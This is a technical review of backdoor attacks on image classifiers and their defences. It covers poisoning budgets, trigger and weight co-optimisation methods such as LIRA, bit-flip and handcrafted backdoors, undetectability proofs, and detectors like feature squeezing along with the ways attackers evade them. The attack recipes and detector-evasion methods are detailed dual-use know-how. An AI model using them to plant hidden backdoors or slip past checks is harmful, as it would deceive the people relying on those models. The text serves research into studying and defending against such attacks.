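Everyday objects also set off the backdoor by accident. In Dao and colleagues' 2024 tests with the fake beard, similar-looking objects activated it 51% of the time, and other people wearing the beard activated it 12.5% of the time. Adding a loss term to discourage activation by other wearers cut their rate to 3.9%, but the rate for similar-looking objects barely changed. Someone misidentified by accident could report the problem, a risk that an unusual digital patch mostly avoids.

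### Why poisoning attacks use a fixed budget

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds the smallest workable c by checking after each run whether the label has changed, which takes one pass through the network. A poisoner can't check this quickly, because a network must train on the poisoned images before their effect can be measured. Trying 20 values of c would take at least 20 training runs, and more in practice because results vary from run to run. The attacker can avoid this search by setting a fixed limit ε on the size of the perturbation and optimizing within it.

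A minimum-distortion search would also stop too early for the label-consistent attack. The smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate leaves the image at the decision boundary, where the slope of the cross-entropy in a two-class network is 0.5. Going further brings the slope closer to 1 and makes the network depend more on the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that larger perturbations gave a higher attack success rate. Their L2 budget of 300 is 1.18 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, while Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distortion of only 0.33 to reach a random wrong label on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Raising κ would push the image past the boundary too, but the attacker would then be choosing κ instead of ε, without knowing how visible the result would be.

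A limit is also preferable because people who check training data look at individual images, and one badly distorted image can expose the whole set. A limit of 16/255 applies to every image, while a penalty with a single weight can leave some images nearly unchanged and badly distort others, as feature collision did to the cat.

The smallest workable budget also depends on how many images the attacker can poison. Dao and colleagues varied both for the tennis ball:

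| Share of target class poisoned | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 16/255 | Limit of 48/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| 30% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 87.1% |

Poisoning 30% of the class with changes of at most 4 steps worked better than poisoning 10% with changes of up to 48. An attacker worried about close inspection of individual images can therefore use fainter perturbations on more of them, but someone who samples the class may then come across one. With 30% of the class poisoned, raising the limit from 16 to 48 steps lowered the ASR, which Dao and colleagues attribute to noisier perturbations that obscure the trigger's features.

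## Optimising the trigger and the model together

A data poisoner has to predict how the victim's training will respond to altered images, but an attacker who supplies the finished model runs the training and can adjust the trigger and the weights together. They can make the trigger fainter and change the weights more, or make it stronger and change them less. Earlier retraining attacks fixed the trigger before retraining began, so they could then adjust only the weights.

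In the linear example, an optimised trigger of length s works once the attacker has lengthened the margin's gradient by w = 5/s − 5:

| Trigger length s | Increase in gradient length w |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 45 |

Shortening the trigger from 1.0 to 0.9 increases the required weight change by only 0.56, but shortening it from 0.2 to 0.1 increases it by 25. An attacker with a very faint trigger can therefore avoid more than half of the weight change by making the trigger slightly stronger. The length can't reach zero, because a triggered image would then be identical to a clean one.

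### The joint objective

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, put both kinds of change into one problem. For an image x and a target label t, the attacker chooses an altered image x′ and weights θ that minimise

loss(x′, t; θ) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖ + μ · damage(θ),

where damage measures how far the model's answers on other images change. If the weights stay fixed, this is the weighted sum of loss and distortion used to make adversarial examples. If the image stays fixed, it is a poisoning attack that makes the model mislabel one unaltered image.

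The best image depends on the weights and the best weights depend on the image, so Pang and colleagues alternate between them:

1. Keep the model fixed and move the image towards the target label with PGD.
2. Keep the image fixed and retrain the model on its original training data, mixed with copies of the altered image that carry the target label.

The process usually settled in fewer than 20 rounds. The objective resembles Carlini and Wagner's, but the image step is a fixed-budget attack with a default L∞ limit of 8/255. It uses neither the margin loss nor a search over c.

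### How strong the mutual reinforcement was

Pang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, traffic signs (GTSRB), skin lesion photographs, and a 20-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 test images per dataset, each with a random target label. They measured the perturbation as a share of what PGD alone would need, and the damage as a share of what poisoning alone would cause.

They use "mutual reinforcement" for two effects. One, leverage, is that a small increase in either the perturbation or the damage allows a much larger reduction in the other, with the model's confidence in the target label held constant. On traffic signs, allowing 5% of the full perturbation cut the damage by more than 48%. On CIFAR-10, allowing 10% of the full damage cut the perturbation by 37%. (The paper's sentence with this figure refers to the damage instead of the perturbation, evidently by mistake.)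 The reduction was about ten times the increase on traffic signs and nearly four times on CIFAR-10.

The absolute gains in accuracy are less impressive. When the model had to give the target label a probability of 0.9, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points on traffic signs and 0.12 on CIFAR-10. Halving the loss on traffic signs therefore recovers about 0.13 points, which few customers would notice. The trade-off matters more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

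The proposed explanation for leverage is geometric. To make a model mislabel an unaltered image, poisoning has to push the decision boundary outwards until it encloses that image. This bulge also changes the model's labels for any other images inside it. If the attacker moves the image part of the way towards the boundary, a lower bulge is enough. In many dimensions, a bulge's volume shrinks much faster than its height. For a shallow cap of a sphere in 50 dimensions, lowering the height by 10% removes about 93% of the volume. The argument assumes a flat original boundary and evenly spread images, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

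Amplification means that the two changes achieve more together than either could alone. On the skin-lesion network, 20% of the full perturbation gave the target label a probability of about 0.25, and 20% of the full damage gave it about 0.4. Using both gave it more than 0.8, which Pang and colleagues present as more than the sum of the two separate effects.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because probabilities don't simply add. Take a two-class network in which the target trails by 5 logits. A change that raises its probability to 0.25 adds 3.9 logits, and one that raises it to 0.4 adds 4.6. Together they put the target 3.5 logits ahead, with a probability of 0.97, so the attacker benefits from combining them even if neither affects the other. The changes probably do interact, since a longer gradient makes the same perturbation more effective, but this interaction can't be distinguished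 from the nonlinearity of softmax using the reported probabilities alone.

The trade-off also affects which type of inspection is likely to catch the attack. Pang and colleagues raised the perturbation from zero to 35% of its full size on the ImageNet subset. One detector of altered inputs then caught 53% of attacks, up from 17%, while a detector of altered models caught 44%, down from 63%.

### From one image to a trigger

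In those experiments, each altered model had to mislabel only one image. For a trigger, Pang and colleagues use a shared pattern p and a mask m, combined with the image in the same way as in Neural Cleanse, and minimise

average loss((1 − m) · x + m · p, t; θ) + λ · Σ m + μ · damage(θ).

Adam updates the pattern and mask, and Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution keeps both between 0 and 1. The substitution is the only distinctive part of the Carlini–Wagner attack in this version.

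They compared the result with the Trojaning attack, which first designs a pattern to activate chosen neurons and then retrains the model. Retraining can change how those neurons respond, so that the pattern no longer suits them. Joint optimisation avoids this mismatch. It raised the ASR by 39 percentage points on traffic signs, with a square trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, and by 36 points on CIFAR-10, with a square 30% as wide as the image and 20% transparent.

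These triggers are less noticeable than the originals but still perceptible. A square that is 70% transparent can change a pixel value by 76 steps out of 255.

### A different perturbation for every image

A shared pattern has to suit every image. Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), removed this restriction by training a second network, g, that produces a separate perturbation for each image. The classifier's weights θ minimise

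½ · loss(x, y; θ) + ½ · loss(x + g(x), t; θ), subject to ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. The network g trains only on the second term. Hayes and Danezis had also trained a network to produce perturbations, but theirs made shared patterns for a classifier that stayed fixed.

If both networks change at every step, the trigger may succeed so quickly that the classifier stops improving on clean images. Doan and colleagues therefore trained the classifier with a trigger network that they replaced only once per pass through the data. After 50 passes, they froze the trigger network g and trained only the classifier.

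They set ε to 0.005, which is about 1.3 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They tested a version with one target label and a version that moves each class to the next one:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR, one target | ASR, each class to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58% | 100% | 59% |

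The 59% is close to the best possible result. The model must classify an image correctly before it can move it to the next class, and it does so for only 58% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images.

LIRA's limit on the perturbation is about a thirtieth of the average L∞ distortion that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to reach a random target on an ordinary MNIST network, and less than half of the average on CIFAR-10. The networks differ, but on MNIST a perturbation this small could hardly succeed unless the model had learned to respond to it.

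LIRA uses cross-entropy as its loss and keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit, rather than looking for the smallest perturbation that works. Doan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance for limits between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, however, no value changes by more than about a quarter of a brightness step, so rounding to whole steps when the image is saved in an ordinary file would erase the trigger. At 0.005, rounding leaves changes of either zero or one step. A success rate measured before rounding may therefore not hold for saved images.

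Doan and colleagues also tested the trigger on people, which most papers on faint triggers omit. They took 25 traffic-sign images and made a triggered copy of each. After learning how the attack worked, 40 people judged which of the 50 images were genuine. They repeated the test for other attacks:

| Attack | Triggered images judged genuine | Genuine images judged triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
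| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Artificial reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| LIRA | 60.8% | 40.0% |

People judged 60.8% of LIRA's triggered images genuine, and 60.0% of the unaltered ones, so their answers were almost unrelated to whether the trigger was present. For WaNet, the figures were 38.6% of triggered images and 82.6% of unaltered ones. The test covers only one kind of picture, but it is better evidence that LIRA's trigger is imperceptible than any norm or similarity score could be.

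Doan and colleagues describe LIRA as the first attack to learn both the trigger function and the classifier. Pang and colleagues had already optimised both, but with one pattern for all images. LIRA's pattern varies between images, which makes it harder to recognise, but the attacker has to run the trigger function g on every image they want to alter, so it suits uploaded files and not stickers. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a related attack by Doan and others from the same year as LIRA. It adds a penalty on the distance between the model's internal features for clean and triggered images, so the trigger leaves less trace inside the network as well as in the pixels.

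### Changing weights without retraining

LIRA limits the perturbation strictly but lets the weights change freely as long as clean accuracy stays high. An attacker who tampers with a model already in a computer's memory may be able to change only a few bits. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, therefore set explicit limits on both sides:

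minimise clean loss + γ · trigger loss, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and at most b flipped bits.

The trigger also shifts pixels slightly, with a separate limit that keeps the shifts smooth. On an ImageNet classifier, the attack reached an attack success rate of 95% by flipping 10 of the model's 88 million bits. Because the search chooses the bits and the perturbation together, it can look for weights whose change has the greatest effect on that trigger.

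In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edit the weights directly instead of training them. Their attack finds neurons that the network can do without, strengthens their response to the trigger and connects them to the target's logit. For the image-processing layers of deeper networks, they combine these edits with an adversarial perturbation. They call this a meet-in-the-middle attack because the perturbation carries the signal from the pixels to a hidden layer and the edited weights carry it from there to the output.

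The perturbation maximises the average difference

‖h(x with patch) − h(x)‖₁,

where h gives the activations of the chosen hidden layer. The target label doesn't appear in this formula, because the edited weights determine which label the signal produces. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, by contrast, has to move the target's logit past all the others using the image alone.

Hong and colleagues, who include Carlini, optimise the trigger with 50 signed-gradient steps of 2/255 rather than with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The only constraint on the patch is that its pixel values be valid. The attacker accepts a clearly visible trigger in exchange for easier weight edits. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 96% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point from 92%. On a face-recognition network, attack success and clean accuracy were both 99%. The method used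 50 to 250 sample images and needed no access to the training data.

### A trigger aligned with a planted direction

The most recent of these methods first makes the model more responsive to a chosen direction in its activations, then searches for a trigger that moves activations in that direction. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, add a linear layer just before a classifier's output layer and train the network normally. They find the direction, u, that best separates the added layer's activations for a source class from those for a target class. They keep only the largest entries of u and transform the added layer's weights to strengthen its response in that direction. Finally, they merge the added layer into the output layer, which restores the classifier's original architecture.

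To make the trigger, they use Adam to find one perturbation for images of the source class that minimises

−average of h(x + δ) · u + λ · ‖δ‖₂²,

where h gives the activations of the added layer. The first term rewards alignment with the planted direction, and the second keeps the trigger small. The search also limits each value of δ to 30/255. It has some resemblance to the Carlini–Wagner attack:

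| | Carlini–Wagner, L2 version | Eggen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Squared L2 penalty | Squared L2 penalty and an L∞ limit |
| Measure of success | Margin of the target class | Alignment with the planted direction |
| Point at which success stops mattering | Target leads by κ | None |
| Balance between the terms | Search over c for each image | One λ for each pair of classes |
| Images per perturbation | One | Up to 500 |
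| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |

The alignment objective's lack of a stopping point matters most, because the attacker has to choose the trigger's size through λ and then check whether the trigger works. Suppose alignment rises by 5 for each unit of the trigger's length s, as the margin does in the linear example. The objective is then −5s + λs², which is smallest at s = 2.5/λ. If the label changes at a length of 1, a λ of 5 gives a trigger half as long as needed, while a λ of 1 gives one 2.5 times as long as needed. With Carlini and Wagner's hinge, any large enough c gives a length of 1.

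Tests on a ResNet-18 that classifies blood cells show the same dependence. The ASR was 100% with λ = 5, 96% with λ = 15 and 35% with λ = 30. In their main experiments, Eggen and colleagues used values of λ from 1 to 16.5.

They also varied the strength of the planted direction on the same network, which gives a direct view of the trade between weight change and attack success:

| Strength in the weights | ASR | Clean accuracy |
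|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 80.7% |

Raising the strength to 0.1 increases ASR by 73 points with no measurable loss of accuracy. Raising it further adds 3 points of ASR but lowers accuracy by 17.5 points. The main experiments used a strength of 0.1.

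Those experiments covered 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. Eggen and colleagues also applied the same triggers to the clean versions of the models, a control that many trigger papers lack. The ASR averaged 53% on the clean models and 93% on the altered ones. For one pair of blood-cell classes, planting the direction raised the ASR from 19% to 96%. In five of the 16 cases, however, the trigger already succeeded at least 80% of the time on the clean model, so it worked mostly as an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

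Not all the triggers are faint. After the search, Eggen and colleagues halved the perturbation for ResNet-18 and doubled it for the Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This changed the limit from 30/255 to 15/255 for ResNet-18 and to 60/255 for the Vision Transformer, which is more than seven times the common limit of 8/255. They call the loss of clean accuracy minimal, but it reached 9 points on ResNet-18, compared with at most 3 on the Vision Transformer.

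### What the undetectability claims assume

Hong and colleagues argue that no automated method can find every backdoor in a network's weights, just as no program can find every malicious feature in other software. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues tried to prove something more precise by constructing a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. An honest supplier draws the weights from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, while the attacker adds a little variance along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. Telling the two distributions apart is a problem called sparse PCA, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it when the added variance is small enough.

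Eggen and colleagues adapted this construction to trained networks, but the proof doesn't apply to them. Training gives the weights an unknown distribution, and the planted direction is no longer random, so a capable defender could estimate it. They conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can tell an altered model from a clean one. They say the strength should be small for this to hold, but don't give a range.

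The conjecture also assumes that the defender has no clean copy of the model and can't train one, which fits a customer who hands all training to an outside company. A defender with a clean copy could compare the output layers, since only those weights differ. The conjecture covers only the weights; the trigger comes from a separate search and may be visible in the image.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on practical networks that adds a sparse signal to a trained model's weights and covers it with random noise. They prove, under the usual assumption that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish this model from the same trained model with noise alone. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was above 93% on all three architectures they tested.

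The comparison model in this proof is therefore a noisy version of the original trained model. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the noise doesn't change the model's answers, so a sound detector has no reason to reject the noisy model. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. If honest suppliers don't add noise, a defender could treat the noise as suspicious, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The proof shows only that the backdoor can hide among noisy models, not among all the models that people publish.

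*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents produced triggers within four pixel levels without gradient optimisation, and that an agent inspecting the weights flagged every altered model with no false alarms.

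## Detecting and removing faint triggers

Defenders can catch a backdoor by inspecting the model's weights, as the AI agent did. They can also alter inputs before the model receives them, search for a pattern that acts as a trigger, or retrain the model to remove the backdoor. Faint triggers are especially vulnerable to altered inputs, because the changes may erase a pattern only a few brightness steps strong.

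### What a tight budget costs the attacker

Reducing an image's 256 levels per colour value to 32 (5 bits) rounds each value to the nearest of 32 levels spaced about 8 steps apart. A change of one step then disappears for about seven values in eight, while for the eighth it crosses the midpoint between two levels and becomes a change of about 8 steps. In a photograph with varied brightness, a pattern that brightens every value by one step therefore keeps its average strength but becomes patchy, and a network that combines thousands of values might still respond to it. The same pattern vanishes on the flat black background of a digit image.

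Some faint triggers can be removed completely. Li and colleagues' hidden text occupies only the two lowest bits of each pixel value, so deleting those bits removes all of it, no matter how long the network has trained on it.

Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. If a pattern alternates between +8 and −8 like a chessboard, halving the image's width and height by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels cancels it. The attacker can avoid this with a smoother pattern, which has the same sign throughout each block and so keeps its full strength. But Sen and colleagues' participants noticed large uniform changes sooner than small ones, so a trigger that survives resizing may also be easier to see.

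JPEG compression also removes fine detail first, but it does not reliably remove faint changes. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, cite an experiment on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 16 steps. Even compression at JPEG quality 10 out of 100, which visibly damages a picture, undid at most 30% of the successful attacks.

In the linear example, if such a filter removes a fifth of the trigger's effect, the attacker must either lengthen the trigger from 1 to 1.25 or retrain the model to respond a quarter more strongly. If the model is fixed, the attacker can only lengthen the trigger. A Carlini–Wagner perturbation with κ = 0 is the most vulnerable to the filter because it has no margin to lose.

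### Feature squeezing against Carlini–Wagner examples

Xu and colleagues used this weakness to detect adversarial examples. Their method, feature squeezing, runs the model on the original image and on a simplified ("squeezed") copy, then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. The total ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of a different class each time. An ordinary photograph should score near 0. The defender sets the threshold so that about 5% of legitimate images exceed it, which requires no adversarial examples.

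They used three kinds of squeezer: reduced colour depth, a median filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window, and a filter that averages similar patches from different parts of the image. The table shows how often a CIFAR-10 network recovered the correct label when they squeezed Carlini–Wagner examples, which they had made with enough confidence to be hard to reject:

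| Squeezer | L0 examples | L2 examples | L∞ examples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 4-bit colour | 7% | 84% | 69% | 93.1% |
| Median, 2 × 2 window | 88% | 87% | 84% | 89.3% |
| Averaging similar patches | 11% | 84% | 80% | 91.2% |

Reducing colour depth hardly affects the L0 examples, because rounding can't undo a few very large changes. The median filter removes these changes easily, since an isolated extreme pixel is seldom the middle value of its window. The defender can't know which attack to expect, so the detector runs several squeezers and keeps the highest score.

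An early note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. With the combined detector, Xu and colleagues caught at least 98% of the successful Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, whichever norm the attack minimised. On ImageNet they caught at least 91% and wrongly flagged 8.3% of legitimate images.

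The detector did much worse against simpler attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught 21% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and 55% from its iterative version. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes, which squeezing can't remove. That explanation fits the fast gradient sign method but not the iterative version, which had a smaller average distortion than the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack under both L∞ (0.008 against 0.012) and L2 (0.37 against 0.45). The iterative version could succeed with any wrong label and kept raising the loss until its steps ran out. This may have mattered more than the size of the change.

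### Attackers who knew about the squeezers

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed an attack to evade it by adding a term to the Carlini–Wagner L2 objective that penalises the difference between the predictions on the original and squeezed images. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack restarts from several random points in the hope that one result still works after rounding.

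The attack succeeded every time against an early version of the detector. Xu and colleagues then ran it on a more accurate MNIST network with a much stricter threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, on 44% when the target was the next digit, and on 24% when the target was the least likely digit.

Those successes needed very visible changes, with an average L∞ distortion of about 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Xu and colleagues clipped the finished perturbations to 0.3, the success rates fell to 1% or less. This result may overstate the detector's strength, because the attack chose its changes without that limit, and clipping them afterwards is likely to break an example that depends on all of them. A search that respected the limit from the start could succeed more often.

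In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past feature squeezing's combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks in stronger configurations, with little visible distortion. Feature squeezing is therefore best seen as a way to raise the distortion an attacker needs. The early detection rates applied to attacks designed to minimize distortion.

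Xu and colleagues gained some further protection by varying the cutoff between black and white at random, which lowered the three success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised them again to 47%, 35% and 29%, but with still larger changes.

These figures don't carry over directly to triggers, because a backdoored model has trained on its trigger and may respond to it with a wide margin. If the trigger survives squeezing, the model predicts the same wrong label before and after, and the detector doesn't flag the input. Liao and colleagues tested blurring directly on faint triggers and found that the optimised perturbation lost part of its ASR but the plain grid lost hardly any. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* simply assumes that any trigger meant for realistic use can tolerate compression and resizing.

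### Why a search for a patch can miss a faint pattern

Trigger inversion works without damaging the trigger, but it relies on a guess about the trigger's shape. Neural Cleanse, for example, penalises the sum of the mask values, which suits a small opaque patch. A 4 × 4 patch has a sum of only 16, since each of its pixels has a mask value of 1.

If the trigger changes all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps, the mask has to mix about 6% pure black or white into each mid-grey pixel. Over the whole image, these amounts add up to about 65, four times the total for the patch, although the patch is far easier to see. Other labels may need patterns no larger than this, in which case the target label doesn't stand out.

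The mask also poorly reproduces a pattern that is added to the image. Mixing in 6% white brightens a black pixel by about 16 steps and a nearly white one by about 1, whereas the trigger adds 8 to both. Li and colleagues' results with Neural Cleanse showed that a faint pattern can still be detected if the backdoor leaves some other small shortcut to the same label.

Other detectors measure something besides the trigger's extent. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) lists more than twenty by the signal they rely on. STRIP checks whether a prediction stays suspiciously constant when the input changes, Spectral Signatures looks for outliers among the model's features, and FreeEagle looks for abnormal activations. Riaz and Yu also found that detectors generally assume a high attack success rate (ASR), so an attacker can escape them by lowering it.

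### Searching in the last hidden layer

Instead of searching among pixels, a defender can search among the features from which the last layer calculates its logits. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do this for each class k by finding the shortest vector s that, when added to the features of every clean image, makes the model choose k:

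minimise ½‖s‖₂² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j,

where hᵢ are the features of image i and w are the last layer's weights for each class. This is a minimum-distortion problem like Carlini and Wagner's, but a much easier one. The last layer is linear, so every constraint is linear too, and the problem has a single bowl with one lowest point. A standard solver finds the exact answer without a trade-off constant, restarts or a margin loss.

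Training a backdoor pulls the target class's decision boundary closer to the images of other classes, so the vector for that class should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues convert the vector lengths to standard scores, the number of standard deviations from the average over all classes. On a CIFAR-10 model with the LIRA backdoor, the target class scored −2.62 and the next lowest class −0.34. The lowest score on a clean model was −1.48. The method identified the target class for all six attacks on all three datasets they tried.

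The threshold has to be chosen carefully. It was −2 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where one class already scored −2.45 in a clean model. A defender with a new dataset would need some clean models, or a good guess, to set the threshold.

To remove the backdoor, they fine-tune the model on a small clean dataset, equal to 5% of the training data. The loss has an ordinary part and a second part that adds the target's vector s to each image's features and asks for the correct label anyway. The model thus learns to ignore a shift like the one the trigger causes, although the defender never finds the trigger. These are averages over six attacks on ResNet-18 models:

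| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

Before fine-tuning, fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. The next two methods change how fine-tuning works. The new method did well on both datasets without losing much accuracy, though it wasn't the best in every column. FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10, and SAU left lower ASRs but lost more accuracy.

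The LIRA backdoor's faint trigger did not protect it here. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 0.11%, while accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.8%. Even fine-pruning, an older method, reduced the attack success rate to 0.24%. People could hardly tell LIRA's triggered images from genuine ones, but these methods don't work by inspecting images.

The method assumes that only one class is a target. If every class has its own trigger, there may be no vector that stands out. Li and colleagues got past Neural Cleanse in the same way. Iwahana and colleagues' main experiments used existing attacks, not ones designed to evade their method, so those results apply to attackers who don't know about it.

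### Working triggers without the original

Those ASRs also measure only the original trigger's success. A low ASR shows that this trigger no longer works, but another pattern might still exploit what the model learned.

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021) built such patterns for ImageNet classifiers without the original trigger or any training data. They put a noise-removing network in front of the poisoned classifier and averaged its outputs over many noisy copies of an image. This makes the combined classifier more robust, and adversarial examples for robust classifiers tend to contain features that people can recognise. They then used a variant of PGD to make large untargeted perturbations of a test image.

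On poisoned classifiers, these perturbed images contained dense patches of colour that were much rarer on clean ones. A person picked out a suspicious region and either cropped it or made a new patch from its colours. The patch came from one image but worked across the test set. The table compares the best of the new patches with the original trigger, on classifiers with many classes:

| Poisoning method | Original trigger's ASR | Best new patch's ASR |
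|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.60% | 89.20% |
| Hidden-trigger poisoning (Saha and colleagues) | 74.55% | 82.30% |
| Label-consistent attack (Turner and colleagues) | 58.95% | 67.90% |

Picking the best of several patches slightly favours the new ones, but the control is convincing. When Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to a clean classifier, the two patches they show raised its error rate to only 8.04% and 1.84%. The new patches therefore worked because of the poisoning, not because of a weakness common to all classifiers. A black-and-white trigger, coloured to blend in with photographs of pandas, had an ASR of 75.8%, while noisy crops that looked nothing like it reached 88.6% and 83.0%.

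People other than its maker can therefore use a backdoor. The evidence is weaker for faint triggers, since the triggers tested were all visible patches. A weak pattern spread over the whole image might leave no compact region for a person to crop. Sun and colleagues kept a person in the procedure because, they argued, an attacker could design triggers to fool an automatic selector.

### What standard defences leave behind

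*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues more generally that a trigger shifts an image's features mostly in one direction d, and that the last layer of a backdoored model gives that direction a large weight for the target class. Any other change to the image that shifts the features along d will therefore also raise the target's logit.

Many changes to a trigger should leave its effect intact, because a network compresses its input. The models in the paper turn the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features. For small changes, where the network is roughly linear, there are at least 2,560 independent directions in pixel space that don't alter the features. A small change to the trigger in any of these directions gives a different pattern with the same effect. But the new patterns aren't guaranteed to be faint or to produce valid pixels.

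*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* calls the existence of alternative triggers an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The argument assumes, among other things, that the trigger tolerates small disturbances, that most images shift in nearly the same direction, and that the remaining effects on the target's logit are small. If the first assumption holds, some alternatives exist trivially, since slightly disturbed copies of the trigger still work. Experiments are needed to determine whether very different triggers work as well.

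To find them, the paper uses a feature-guided attack. It estimates d by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of triggered ones, then looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

−cross-entropy(x′, t) + β · φ(x′) · d, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where φ gives the features and β sets the weight of the guidance. The search is PGD with an extra term, and it uses neither the Carlini–Wagner margin loss nor its distortion penalty. The direction itself seems well chosen. Moving the features of 100 clean images along d raised the target's average probability from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the trigger's usual shift.

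The paper then used two defences to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in the way that most harms its performance. NAD fine-tunes it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean model. In this test, the clean model had been trained on the full unpoisoned dataset, so a defender who had it could simply use it instead of the repaired one.

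| Backdoor | After BAN: original trigger | After BAN: alternatives | After NAD: original trigger | After NAD: alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These results lack the control that Sun and colleagues provided. The paper tests the original triggers on clean models, where they do no better than chance, but it reports no feature-guided search on a clean model. The alternative triggers are separate perturbations for each image, like ordinary adversarial examples. In the paper's main tests of the search, the smallest limit on the perturbation was 8/255, more than twice the average distortion that Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A clean network might therefore have resisted the search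 no better than the repaired ones.

The guidance term rewards movement along d, so the finished images will move along d whether or not that movement is necessary. Estimating d also requires the original trigger, which an outsider wouldn't have. Ordinary targeted PGD doesn't need the trigger. At 8/255, it reached the target on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four unrepaired backdoors, but on only 22% for Input-Aware, which uses a network to generate a different trigger for each image.

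The paper also fine-tuned models on the alternative triggers, with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a new search at 8/255 still succeeded more than 95% of the time for every ResNet-18 backdoor except Input-Aware. This shows that unlearning one set of perturbations doesn't prevent new ones, but short training on a fixed set of adversarial examples could fail in the same way on a clean model. The safest conclusion is that a low ASR for the original trigger isn't enough to show that the backdoor is gone. The paper recommends repairs that target a feature direction rather than a pixel pattern, as Iwahana and colleagues' fine-tuning does. Testing that fine-tuning would require running the same search on both a repaired and a clean model.

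### Trapdoors: a backdoor planted by the defender

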